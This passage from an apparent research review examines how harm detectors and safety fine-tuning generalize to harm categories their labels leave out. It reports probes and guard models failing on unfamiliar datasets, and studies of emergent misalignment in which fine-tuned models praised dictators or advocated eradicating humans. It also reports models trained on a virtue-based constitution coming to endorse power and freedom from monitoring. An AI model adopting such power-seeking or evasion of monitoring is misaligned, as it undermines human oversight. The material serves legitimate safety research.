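The strong model also retains what it had learned about other tasks. In the simulation, a second task's direction had a similarity of 0.3 to the target's, and weak-to-strong training left the neurons for that task where they were. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels pulled them towards the target direction, to an alignment of about 0.8, before it had finished learning the target. Awano and Suzuki present this as an advantage of weak-to-strong training, but much of it comes from choosing inputs in the right subspace, because the ordinary fine-tuning draws its inputs from the whole space. The comparison therefore doesn't show that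 weak labels are better than correct ones.

If harm is a sum of many such tasks, a weak teacher for fraud should elicit fraud without damaging the other categories. But the theorem gives no reason to expect those categories to improve, since it only limits how much they can lose. To elicit eleven categories this way, a developer would need a weak teacher for each and about eleven times as many samples. With s = 128, that is roughly 16,000 before constants. This is a small number of samples, so the main difficulty would be getting competent supervision in every category.

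Training on the categories one after another runs into a further problem, which follows from the condition for preserving other tasks. While task A trains, the theorem protects task B if the ratio

(neurons for A × reward weight of B) / (neurons for B × reward weight of A)

is small. While B trains, the ratio that protects A is the reciprocal, so both can't be small. The guarantee therefore can't protect two categories from each other, let alone eleven. This is a limit of the proof, and real training may not suffer from it, but the theorem doesn't justify eliciting a long list of harms in sequence.

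Awano and Suzuki also leave out the model's final layer, which combines the neurons into a reward. They point out that training it on one task's labels would push the weights for all the other tasks towards zero, because those labels contain no information about the other tasks. A reward model trained this way on fraud could keep all its internal features for hate speech but give them little or no weight in its score. They suggest penalizing large changes to the final layer's initial weights.

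### When one set of examples fits two concepts

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat the strong model as a mixture of concepts at right angles to one another, and the weak labels as flawed examples of one of them. They prove that plain fine-tuning on a biased teacher's labels always leaves some error, because the fine-tuned model's answers can only fall somewhere between the teacher's and the original model's. They instead put some weak examples in the strong model's prompt and have it write new labels, so the examples only need to identify the concept.

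They illustrate it with a weak model that answers questions in the voice of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, given other pirate-style answers as examples, kept the voice and correctly named Paul Newman.

This would overcome a supervisor's mistakes within a category, but it is less clear that it would make up for missing categories. Correct examples of refusing fraud fit both "refuse fraud" and "refuse harmful requests", and if the model has both concepts, the examples give it no reason to prefer the second. One example from another category would rule out the narrower concept, so in this framework a little variety may help more than many extra examples of one harm. In the small model, by contrast, a category with few labels has little effect because averaging weights every example equally.

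### Why pre-training matters

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study when a student has the right concept available. In their theory, the concept is a single direction, and pre-training gives the student a starting direction near it. Without pre-training, the student's direction is almost at right angles to the concept, and the student fails to learn even from correct labels when the number of samples is proportional to the dimension.

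If the starting direction is close enough to the concept, training on weak labels pulls the student towards it. The error falls at first, then stops at a floor that grows with the square of the supervisor's bias. The proven limit on the starting angle is between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees, but in simulations it is up to about 50 degrees.

They then trained students from 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B, with 1-billion-parameter models as supervisors. The students learned to predict which answers were more harmless, or more helpful, according to people or a written set of principles. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints couldn't beat their supervisor. Students from later checkpoints could, but performance then fluctuated without much further improvement.

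Across checkpoints, the accuracy of a linear probe correlated closely with the student's success, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness task. This supports the idea that concepts are easier to elicit once they lie along a readable direction. But the correlation is partly expected, because the students were also linear classifiers on frozen activations, and probes trained on correct labels and on weak labels should do well on the same checkpoints.

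A single harmlessness score also can't show whether a model is ready for each harm, because the model could pass the transition for some harms well before others. In the small model, a similarity of 0.8 between two categories corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, and a similarity of 0.2 to 78 degrees. By the standard of the simulations, a good starting direction for fraud would also be a usable start for malware at 37 degrees, but not at 78.

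### Where real harm data may break the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption in the small model is that a high cosine similarity reflects shared harm, since differences in prompt style can raise it too. Shah and colleagues' probes were about 90% accurate on held-out prompts, and their main component implies a similarity of about 0.95. With those figures, the model predicts about 89% accuracy on an unseen category. But Shah and colleagues' combined detector averaged 65% when its harmful and harmless prompts came from two other benchmarks. This rough comparison suggests that much of the apparent shared signal was specific to the dataset. Matched harmless prompts, like those Park and colleagues used, would give a more accurate value for the similarity.

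Real harm categories aren't equally far apart. Maruyama and Pace found that the directions for several kinds of crime were close together and the one for privacy violations was further away. So which categories the labels cover may matter more than how many. Labels for financial crime might help a model a lot with drug crime but only a little with privacy. Labels for four kinds of crime might help it less with hate speech than labels for two unrelated harms would.

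The model also assumes that activations vary equally in every direction, but real activations don't. Replacing cosine similarity with the Mahalanobis version that Ying and colleagues used for truth probes should improve the formulas, but it requires data from the unseen category.

Awano and Suzuki's assumptions, that each task has its own subspace and its own group of neurons, are harder to check. Orgad and colleagues' pruning results, however, suggest that the same weights produce harmful answers across many categories. Because of this overlap, training on one category might transfer to others, which would be better than the theorem guarantees, or it might disturb them.

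A sum may be the wrong way to combine harm categories in any case. An answer that gives dangerous instructions is still unacceptable if it scores well on fraud, hate speech and privacy, so the worst category should decide whether an answer is acceptable. Under that rule, a supervisor that misses one category makes mistakes that accuracy in the others can't offset.

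## Testing harm detectors on harms they were not trained on

The coverage model predicts how well a detector trained on some harms will catch others. Researchers can check these predictions by training a probe on one collection of harmful prompts and testing it on another. Published scores range from nearly perfect to far worse than guessing, partly because the collections differ in much more than the harms they contain.

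### Probes that fail on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's final-layer activation in seven Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same sources, every probe was at least 98.8% accurate.

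The researchers then tested the probes on three new datasets: HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on BeaverTailsEval for four of the models.

| Model | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
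| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions did even worse. None caught more than 7.5% of HarmBench, and the one for Gemma 3 27B caught none of it. Neither reading an earlier layer nor using a base model fixed the problem.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether these prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset. The models evidently had the information needed to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, but the probes failed to find it, even with perfect labels for one dataset.

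### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short word sequences, to examine what the probes had learned. It was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, usually above 95%. High accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't show that a probe detects meaning. The comparison doesn't cover new datasets, so it doesn't show whether probes generalize better than word counts.

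A more revealing experiment used "cleaned" prompts, in which GPT-4o had replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned ones as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the cleaned prompts to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly classified 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest as harmful, such as a question about killing a Python process.

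So the probes relied heavily on phrasing and trigger words. Those cues were nearly enough to classify the training data, where prompts with that phrasing were nearly always harmful. A probe trained on matched pairs, like the ones Park and colleagues built, couldn't use this shortcut. The recovery after rewording is also ambiguous, because a probe that classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless would produce the pattern Wang and colleagues found, doing well on the reworded prompts and badly on HarmBench.

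### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a probe's accuracy on it is the share of prompts that score above a threshold set on other data. This accuracy can fall sharply even if the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues reported only accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether a probe stopped separating harmful prompts from harmless ones or its readings shifted. Suppose a probe's readings average 2 on harmful prompts and −2 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0, it classifies 98% of prompts correctly. If the style of a new dataset lowers every reading by 3, its harmful prompts average −1 and the probe catches only 16% of them. Harmless prompts in the same style would average −5, so the AUROC would still be above 0.99. Against harmless prompts from the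 original source, which still average −2, it would be 0.76.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts (harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack a model). For each of the nine, they trained a probe on the other datasets and measured how well it ranked the left-out malicious prompts above the same pool of harmless prompts. They also measured recall, the share of malicious prompts caught, with the threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless pool.

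| Model | HarmBench AUROC | HarmBench recall | AdvBench AUROC | AdvBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 24% | 0.98 | 78% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.89 | 31% | 0.99 | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.85 | 17% | 0.98 | 21% |

The probes rank prompts far better than one would expect from Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures, although these probes also had more varied training data. Recall is still low, and in Gemma it is low even where the AUROC is 0.98. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when a small group of harmless prompts scores above most harmful ones. A safeguard that must rarely interrupt ordinary users depends on how many harmful prompts score above nearly all harmless ones. David and Fomin trust differences between their scores more than the absolute values, because they scored each left-out dataset with a separate probe and the probes' scales differ.

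The main experiment added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and read the activation at the end of the instruction. With "malicious" and "benign" as the classes, AUROC on HarmBench rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and recall to between 45% and 62%. The meaningless labels A and B improved AUROC about as much but didn't reliably improve recall.

In Gemma, the instruction also raised the average cosine similarity between different datasets' malicious directions from 0.18 to 0.90. How separate a model's harm directions look can therefore depend on what the model has just been asked to do. The instruction changed Llama and Qwen much less, because a direction computed from some datasets already worked well on others without it.

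### Leaving out whole datasets and whole categories

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes on 18 datasets. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across the four main models, AUROC fell by 8 to 16.5 points when the test dataset was left out.

The probe may partly learn to recognize datasets. A classifier using the same activations identified a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, in an attempt to help the harm probe generalize, lowered its accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the signals for source and harm seem to overlap. Six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

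Fomin also left out whole categories, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing label coverage. The direct harmful requests came from two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when only one of the datasets was left out of training, but 44.6% when both were left out and it was trained on jailbreaks and prompt injections. Leaving out the other types of attack lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point for jailbreaks and 0.7 for injections hidden in documents or tool results.

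However, these categories are methods of attack, and AdvBench and HarmBench each contain many kinds of harm. The experiment shows that a detector needs some similar examples, but not whether labels for fraud help it detect malware. The scores also depend on a fixed threshold and on which token the probe reads. On HarmBench, recall was 42.8% at the last token of the user's message and 65.0% at the end of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues located the refusal signal.

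### What a clean test needs

A clean test would change the kind of harm and keep everything else the same. Researchers would remove one category at a time from every source, along with any prompt that also fits a category left in training. Each harmful prompt would have a harmless partner with the same topic and wording. Researchers would report AUROC, and recall at a threshold chosen before they saw the removed category. They would also train a second detector with that category included, to measure how much accuracy the first detector loses without those labels.

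None of these studies meets all of those conditions. Park and colleagues' matched pairs would make such a test fairly easy, since each of 11 rounds could train on 1,000 pairs and test on the 100 from the category left out. The coverage model predicts about 80% accuracy on that category if harms have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and 98% if it is 0.8, so the results could help determine how much the categories share.

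The scores would probably be lower if the harmful and harmless prompts shared a topic. Schwarz (2026), whom Mishra and colleagues cite, found AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.69 on such prompts.

In a complementary test, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, changed the style of harmful and harmless requests through rewording, persuasion and jailbreak wrappers. They compared activation-based detectors with each model's own refusals across 15 models, setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused.

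At the end of the user's instruction, activations depended little on whether the model would refuse. At that point, in every model, a classifier using only the prompt's words ranked harm better than Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their harm signal. Better probes only matched a classifier built on general-purpose sentence embeddings. Just before the reply, detectors caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with the 32% that a phrase-matching program counted as refused. But this gain came from detecting the model's tendency to refuse, and part of it reflected refusals that the program had missed. Such a detector would be least useful for requests that the model has no tendency to refuse.

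### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

Detectors for AI agents have to catch a wider range of harms, because an agent can do damage without writing anything harmful. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) distinguishes harmful content, such as instructions for weaponizing a drone, from unsafe tool use, such as making a payment when the user only authorized a review.

They built matched pairs for both tool use and harmful content. The 180 tool-use pairs had identical messages and final agent actions but different tool descriptions, for example with one omitting which input was a password. In the 258 harmful-content pairs, the scenario and tools were the same, but the agent behaved harmfully in one version.

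Three guard models (separate models trained to label content as safe or unsafe) ranked the unsafe member higher in more than 70% of the content pairs, but did no better than chance on the tool pairs. Their activations still contained the distinction, since a direction computed from other tool pairs ranked up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. The ranking was close to chance when the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, so the direction wasn't just detecting a badly described tool somewhere in the prompt.

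The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use had a cosine similarity near zero in most layers of both general-purpose models. Noise could produce a low similarity, so Jiao and Anderson split each set of pairs in half and compared the directions from the two halves. These similarities reached 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so each direction is stable on its own data. In all three guard models, each direction ranked its own kind of pair more accurately than the other kind.

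The two sets of pairs came from different benchmarks, so the researchers repeated the cross-test within a single benchmark. They first removed the direction that separated all the unsafe examples from the safe ones, then trained a detector for each kind of harm on what remained. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on the kind of harm they were trained on and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other kind.

Removing the shared direction from two groups makes a result below 0.5 likely, because the remainders point in roughly opposite directions, as the fraud and malware residuals did in the toy model. Such a result is therefore weaker evidence of separate signals than it seems. The test shows that each kind of harm has a part of its own, but not how large the removed shared part was.

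The near-zero similarity is better evidence, but the content pairs and tool pairs compare very different things. In Jiao and Anderson's example of a content pair, the safe agent declines and the unsafe one complies, so that direction may partly track refusal. The tool pairs differ in whether a description is missing. A model could represent these two contrasts along different directions and still represent fraud and malware along the same one. The result resembles the split between plain falsehoods and sycophantic lies.

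Jiao and Anderson also trained detectors on five agent benchmarks and tested them on a sixth. They scored them by macro-F1, which averages F1 (a balance of precision and recall) over the safe and unsafe classes. A linear probe on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters averaged 80.7 when its training data included part of every benchmark, but 62.6 on benchmarks left out of its training data. AgentDoG, the best of the three guard models, scored 61.1 on those left-out benchmarks. The guards scored low partly because of their thresholds. Choosing a threshold for each benchmark raised the average score of Qwen3Guard, another of the guards, from 38.4 to 54.4.

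### Results by dataset and category across layers

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* detects harm from how the harm signal changes across layers. Its system, HERALD, finds a harm direction at each layer and measures the prompt along it. A small classifier then uses seven features of these readings, such as how steadily they rise and the layer at which they first become high.

HERALD was trained on the WildGuardMix dataset and tested on eight benchmarks, where its performance varied widely. With OLMo 2 7B, its F1 was 97.4 on HarmBench and 98.4 on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, but only 74.6 on ToxicChat and 73.1 on OpenAI's moderation data. WildJailbreak shares a source with the training data, and the score fell to 95.7 on the 412 WildJailbreak prompts least like that data.

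Jailbreaks also had the earliest signal of any category, at an average of layer 7.4 in Llama 8B and 5.9 in OLMo 2, compared with 14.2 and 13.1 for direct harmful requests. The paper suggests that HERALD performs poorly on ToxicChat and the moderation data because they contain more implicit harms, such as stereotypes, whose signal appears late. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the paper reports detection scores by dataset, not by harm category.

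It also trained HERALD on narrower sources. The table gives F1 with Llama 8B.

| Training data | Test data | F1 | F1 after training on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | HarmBench | 84.9 | 97.6 |
| Aegis | XSTest | 83.8 | 93.7 |
| HarmBench | Aegis | 79.9 | 84.1 |
| HarmBench | WildGuardMix | 80.1 | 86.3 |

The losses are 4 to 13 points, much smaller than the collapse that Wang and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from the metric. On a benchmark with only harmful prompts, an F1 of 85 for the harmful class means catching 74% of them. The choice of training data probably matters more, since even the scores in the right-hand column are mostly for datasets that HERALD was not trained on.

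### Guard models and probes in products

Tests of guard models seldom isolate a harm category that was missing from training either. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard whose training and test taxonomies were designed separately, but 10 of the 12 broad test categories have a loose counterpart in training. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) has a more suitable design, because three of its test categories (extremism, copyright infringement and military conflict) have no corresponding training category.

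The gaming company Roblox tested its guard on benchmarks with harm categories that were not explicitly in its training data. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores of 85.7% on HarmBench, 79.1% on ToxicChat and 69.9% on SafeRLHF. The guard receives a written taxonomy with each prompt, so it can use a description of a harm even if it was trained on no labelled examples of it. This may be a practical way to cover missing categories, but the benchmark prompts also differed in style from the training prompts.

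Labels for a category don't guarantee that a detector learns it. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that the standard deviation of a guard's F1 scores across categories was typically more than 10 points. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that models of every size, from 4 million to 8 billion parameters, failed on a category called harmful advice, with recall of about 14%. The paper attributes this to the category's definition, because advice on committing an act overlaps with the category for the act itself.

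AI companies have also begun to use probes as safeguards, since probes reuse activations the monitored model has already computed and so add little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, describes probes as a cost-effective way to limit misuse but reports that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. This failure can happen even when the kind of harm stays the same, so testing a probe only on new harm categories would miss it.

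### The labels behind these results

Researchers trained nearly all of these detectors on labels they treated as correct. Wang and colleagues labeled prompts by source dataset, so every AdvBench prompt counted as harmful and every Alpaca prompt as harmless. Jiao and Anderson used the benchmarks' own annotations or, for one benchmark, a program that checked what the agent had done. These experiments therefore measure the effect of which harms the training data covers, mixed with the effects of changes in style and source. They don't test what happens when a supervisor labels fraud correctly but consistently mislabels malware.

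## Fine-tuning on some harms and testing on others

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike probing, which only reads its activations. Training on one kind of harm could therefore also change how the model handles others. To measure this, researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of examples and then test it on behaviour those examples don't cover.

### Safety training on a single kind of harm

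Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, first trained Mistral 7B, an open model, only to follow general instructions. They then fine-tuned copies of this "helpful-only" model on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to harmful prompts. The harmful prompts for each copy covered a broad mix of harms, only harassment and bullying, or only illegal activity.

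They produced the safe answers with a method called constitutional AI. The helpful-only model answers a harmful prompt, and a larger model then criticizes and rewrites the answer to fit a written set of principles, called a constitution. They wrote four constitutions, which gave 12 fine-tuned models in all:

- The consequentialist constitution judges actions by their outcomes.
- The deontological one sets duties that hold whatever the outcome.
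- The virtuous one follows Aristotle's account of good character and tells the assistant to use its own judgement.
- The subordinate one tells the assistant to take its goals from humans and obey them.

The test used 240 HarmBench prompts in six categories. Each model answered every prompt five times, and a language model classified each answer as harmful or safe. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over the four constitutions.

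| Test category | Helpful-only model | Trained on a broad mix | Trained on harassment only | Trained on illegal activity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| General harm | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Illegal activity | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
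| All prompts | 92% | 9% | 25% | 13% |

Every category improved in all 12 models. The smallest gain was on misinformation, where the subordinate model trained on harassment still gave harmful answers 52% of the time. Del Pinal and colleagues left HarmBench's copyright category out of the test because even their broadly trained models did badly on it. They suspect that the training prompts contained few good copyright examples. If they are right, training on other harms did not carry over to copyright. But larger models with full safety training also did badly on it, so the category may just be hard.

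Only two of the comparisons are clean tests of an unseen harm. Two language models checked the harassment prompts for chemical or biological content and removed two out of 700, then checked the illegal-activity prompts for misinformation and found none. On chemical and biological prompts, training on harassment alone achieved 67% of the improvement that broad training did. On misinformation, training on illegal activity alone achieved 86%.

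Training on illegal activity looks even better on chemical and biological prompts, where it matched broad training. But the two categories overlap, and nobody screened the illegal-activity prompts for chemical and biological content. For example, one prompt in a separate set of chemical and biological tests is about where to buy party drugs, which could equally count as illegal activity.

The safety tests also contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse more requests of every kind would look safer. The 500 helpful examples should limit this over-refusal, and a test on XSTest's harmless prompts would have measured it.

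### What the ethical framings changed

The best constitution depended on the test. Among the models trained on harassment, the consequentialist one gave the fewest harmful answers to chemical and biological prompts (32%), and the virtuous and subordinate ones gave the most (44%). Among those trained on illegal activity, the virtuous one gave the fewest harmful answers to misinformation prompts (13%), followed by the deontological (15%), consequentialist (24%) and subordinate (29%) ones. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should test a set of principles on new harms as well as familiar ones.

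They also asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics, none of which resembled the training prompts. The helpful-only model took the deontological side on 63% of the statements about duty. After training on harassment prompts, the deontological model did so on 96% and the consequentialist model on 32%. On statements about maximizing happiness, the consequentialist model took the utilitarian side 84% of the time and the deontological model 35%.

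Del Pinal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning brought out a whole ethical character that the model had learned in pretraining. The result is striking given that the training data was about harassment, but there is a simpler explanation. The rewritten answers include reasoning about inviolable dignity in one version and harm to the team in another. A model could learn to apply that vocabulary to the statements without acquiring a character that guides its other behaviour. The subordinate models fit the character explanation less well, because broad training made them hedge on nearly everything, including statements about deferring to authority.

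### Narrow training that makes a model broadly bad

Fine-tuning on one kind of harm can also make a model harmful in other ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then recommended crimes, praised dictators and advocated the eradication of humans when answering questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The second figure is the better guide to how often emergent misalignment occurs.

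In a control experiment, the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the prompts presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course. The model must therefore have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code. Nadaf couldn't reproduce this contrast in the judged answers of a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, which gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. But the first training step shifted the model's preference between aligned and misaligned answers differently for the two datasets, and the difference was in the expected direction.

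In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the result from code to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also had this effect in OpenAI's o3-mini. A reward is only a number and contains very little information about what a malicious assistant is like, so the model probably drew on what it already knew.

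Some researchers have proposed that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by eroding a model's existing safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for insecure code. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Misalignment also appears with less bad data in some domains than in others. When good and bad examples were mixed, 25% bad health advice was enough for mild misalignment, while insecure code had to make up 75% of the mixture. Training GPT-4o on ordinary mistakes, either low-quality human answers to maths questions or vulnerable code from real projects, produced almost no misalignment unless the model also became incoherent. This matters for weak labels because a supervisor's honest errors may be more like those mistakes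 than like deliberately bad advice.

Training on good examples also generalizes beyond their subject. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of examples of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%, although health was unrelated to the original training. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so its general behaviour recovered more completely than its coding.

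### Do the misaligned models share one direction?

Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Soligo and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction between the aligned and misaligned answers of one fine-tuned model. Steering the original model along this direction caused misalignment, and ablating it made many other misaligned models behave better. The same method also yielded directions for particular kinds of misalignment, so a shared direction seems to exist alongside more specific ones, as with truth and harm. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) similarly found that misalignment occupied very few dimensions in models that also process images.

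Nadaf looked for such a structure before any fine-tuning by running the same answer through Qwen 2.5 14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf summarized these differences with four directions per domain. Across four unrelated domains, including code, the resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where random ones would overlap by less than 0.001.

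Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good causal evidence that training on bad advice acts through something the model already had. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't separate the general trait from the narrow behaviour that brought it out.

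In another experiment, Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. This caused more broad misalignment than one would expect from concentrating the data. The small model of label coverage predicts something similar.

Models fine-tuned on different harms may also rely on some of the same attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads by how strongly each moved the model towards its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing each model's top five heads with the original versions cut the share of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports.

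These are large effects, but the final test had only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also built all three directions from answers written by the medical model, which could make the models look more alike than they are. Orgad and colleagues' pruning results also suggest overlap, since weights found from one kind of bad advice mattered for the others.

Models that share a direction can still misbehave in different ways. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found ten sparse autoencoder features that could each control misalignment. Several respond to sarcasm, and the strongest, which they call the toxic persona, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. The toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, but the models trained on insecure code talked more about control and privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful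 recommendations. Steering with this feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which other features could cause.

Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the feature that weakened most normally becomes active at the start of every assistant reply. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. The broad change therefore involves at least a stronger bad character and a weaker default one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in four open models and traced the strengthened features to stories about villains and domination in pretraining text.

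In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the broadest comparison so far, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. They removed any test prompt that shared a subject with the training data, such as requests for malware when the model had trained on insecure code. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed a lot in which behaviours had worsened, which suggests that a single misalignment score hides large differences between models. In nearly every case they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls' misalignment rates stayed close to zero.

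### A single principle in 2023, and what followed

Before either of these lines of work, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic asked whether a model could learn about many harms from one general principle. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, they trained a preference model, which scores answers, to favour whatever is best for humanity. They worded the principle in nine ways, for example by asking which answer would come from someone who deeply loves humanity.

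A language model wrote 97,706 training questions meant to bring out troubling traits in an AI system, such as a stated desire for power or survival. A small model wrote two answers to each question, and a 175-billion-parameter model chose between them using one of the nine wordings. None of the questions targeted ordinary harms such as toxic language or advice on committing crimes.

Kundu and colleagues then tested the preference model on 500 pairs of answers for which four people had agreed on the more harmless one. The 175-billion-parameter version chose correctly more often than a preference model of the same size trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Smaller versions also detected harmlessness fairly well but were poor at recognizing most of the troubling traits. Even the largest version was nearly 60% accurate at spotting an AI's insistence on its own identity,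 only modestly better than chance.

To isolate the effect of the principle, Kundu and colleagues labelled the same questions and answers twice, once with rules against five specific traits and once with the general principle. The model trained on the general labels judged harmlessness better. Since the examples were the same, the general labels must have contained information about harm beyond the five traits.

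This is encouraging for training on incomplete data, but the labels weren't weak. Although the questions were narrow, the model that supplied the labels was as large as the largest student and had its own broad idea of what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues also point out that the approach leaves the AI to decide what is good for humanity.

Anthropic still used general principles in its 2026 constitution for Claude, which aims for "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", according to *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026). Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn fine-tuned models with either a virtue-based constitution or a subordinate one, much like those in the emergent alignment study. More safety training with the virtuous constitution reduced ordinary harmful answers, but it also made models more likely to endorse and pursue power, resources and freedom from monitoring.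 The subordinate models showed the least power-seeking and the most ordinary harm.

Training a model for one kind of safety can therefore make it worse at another. This is probably because the virtuous constitution values autonomy and dignity, so the models may have generalized faithfully from principles that conflict with human control. By contrast, Kundu and colleagues used a principle that put humanity's interests above the model's own, and in their experiment training against power-seeking helped with ordinary harms.

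### A shared trait or similar prompts?

There are two main explanations for why narrow training changes a model's behaviour on harms it left out. The training may shift a trait that affects all of the model's behaviour, such as the assistant's character. Or the test prompts may be similar enough to the training prompts that the model treats them the same way.

For emergent misalignment, the first explanation has strong support. Questions about ruling the world don't resemble requests for Python code, and the educational control kept the code while changing the implied intent. The steering results also show that a few internal features can cause misbehaviour on unrelated topics. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument that training would produce such a trait because the broad solution fits the data better and is more stable than one that applies only to the narrow task.

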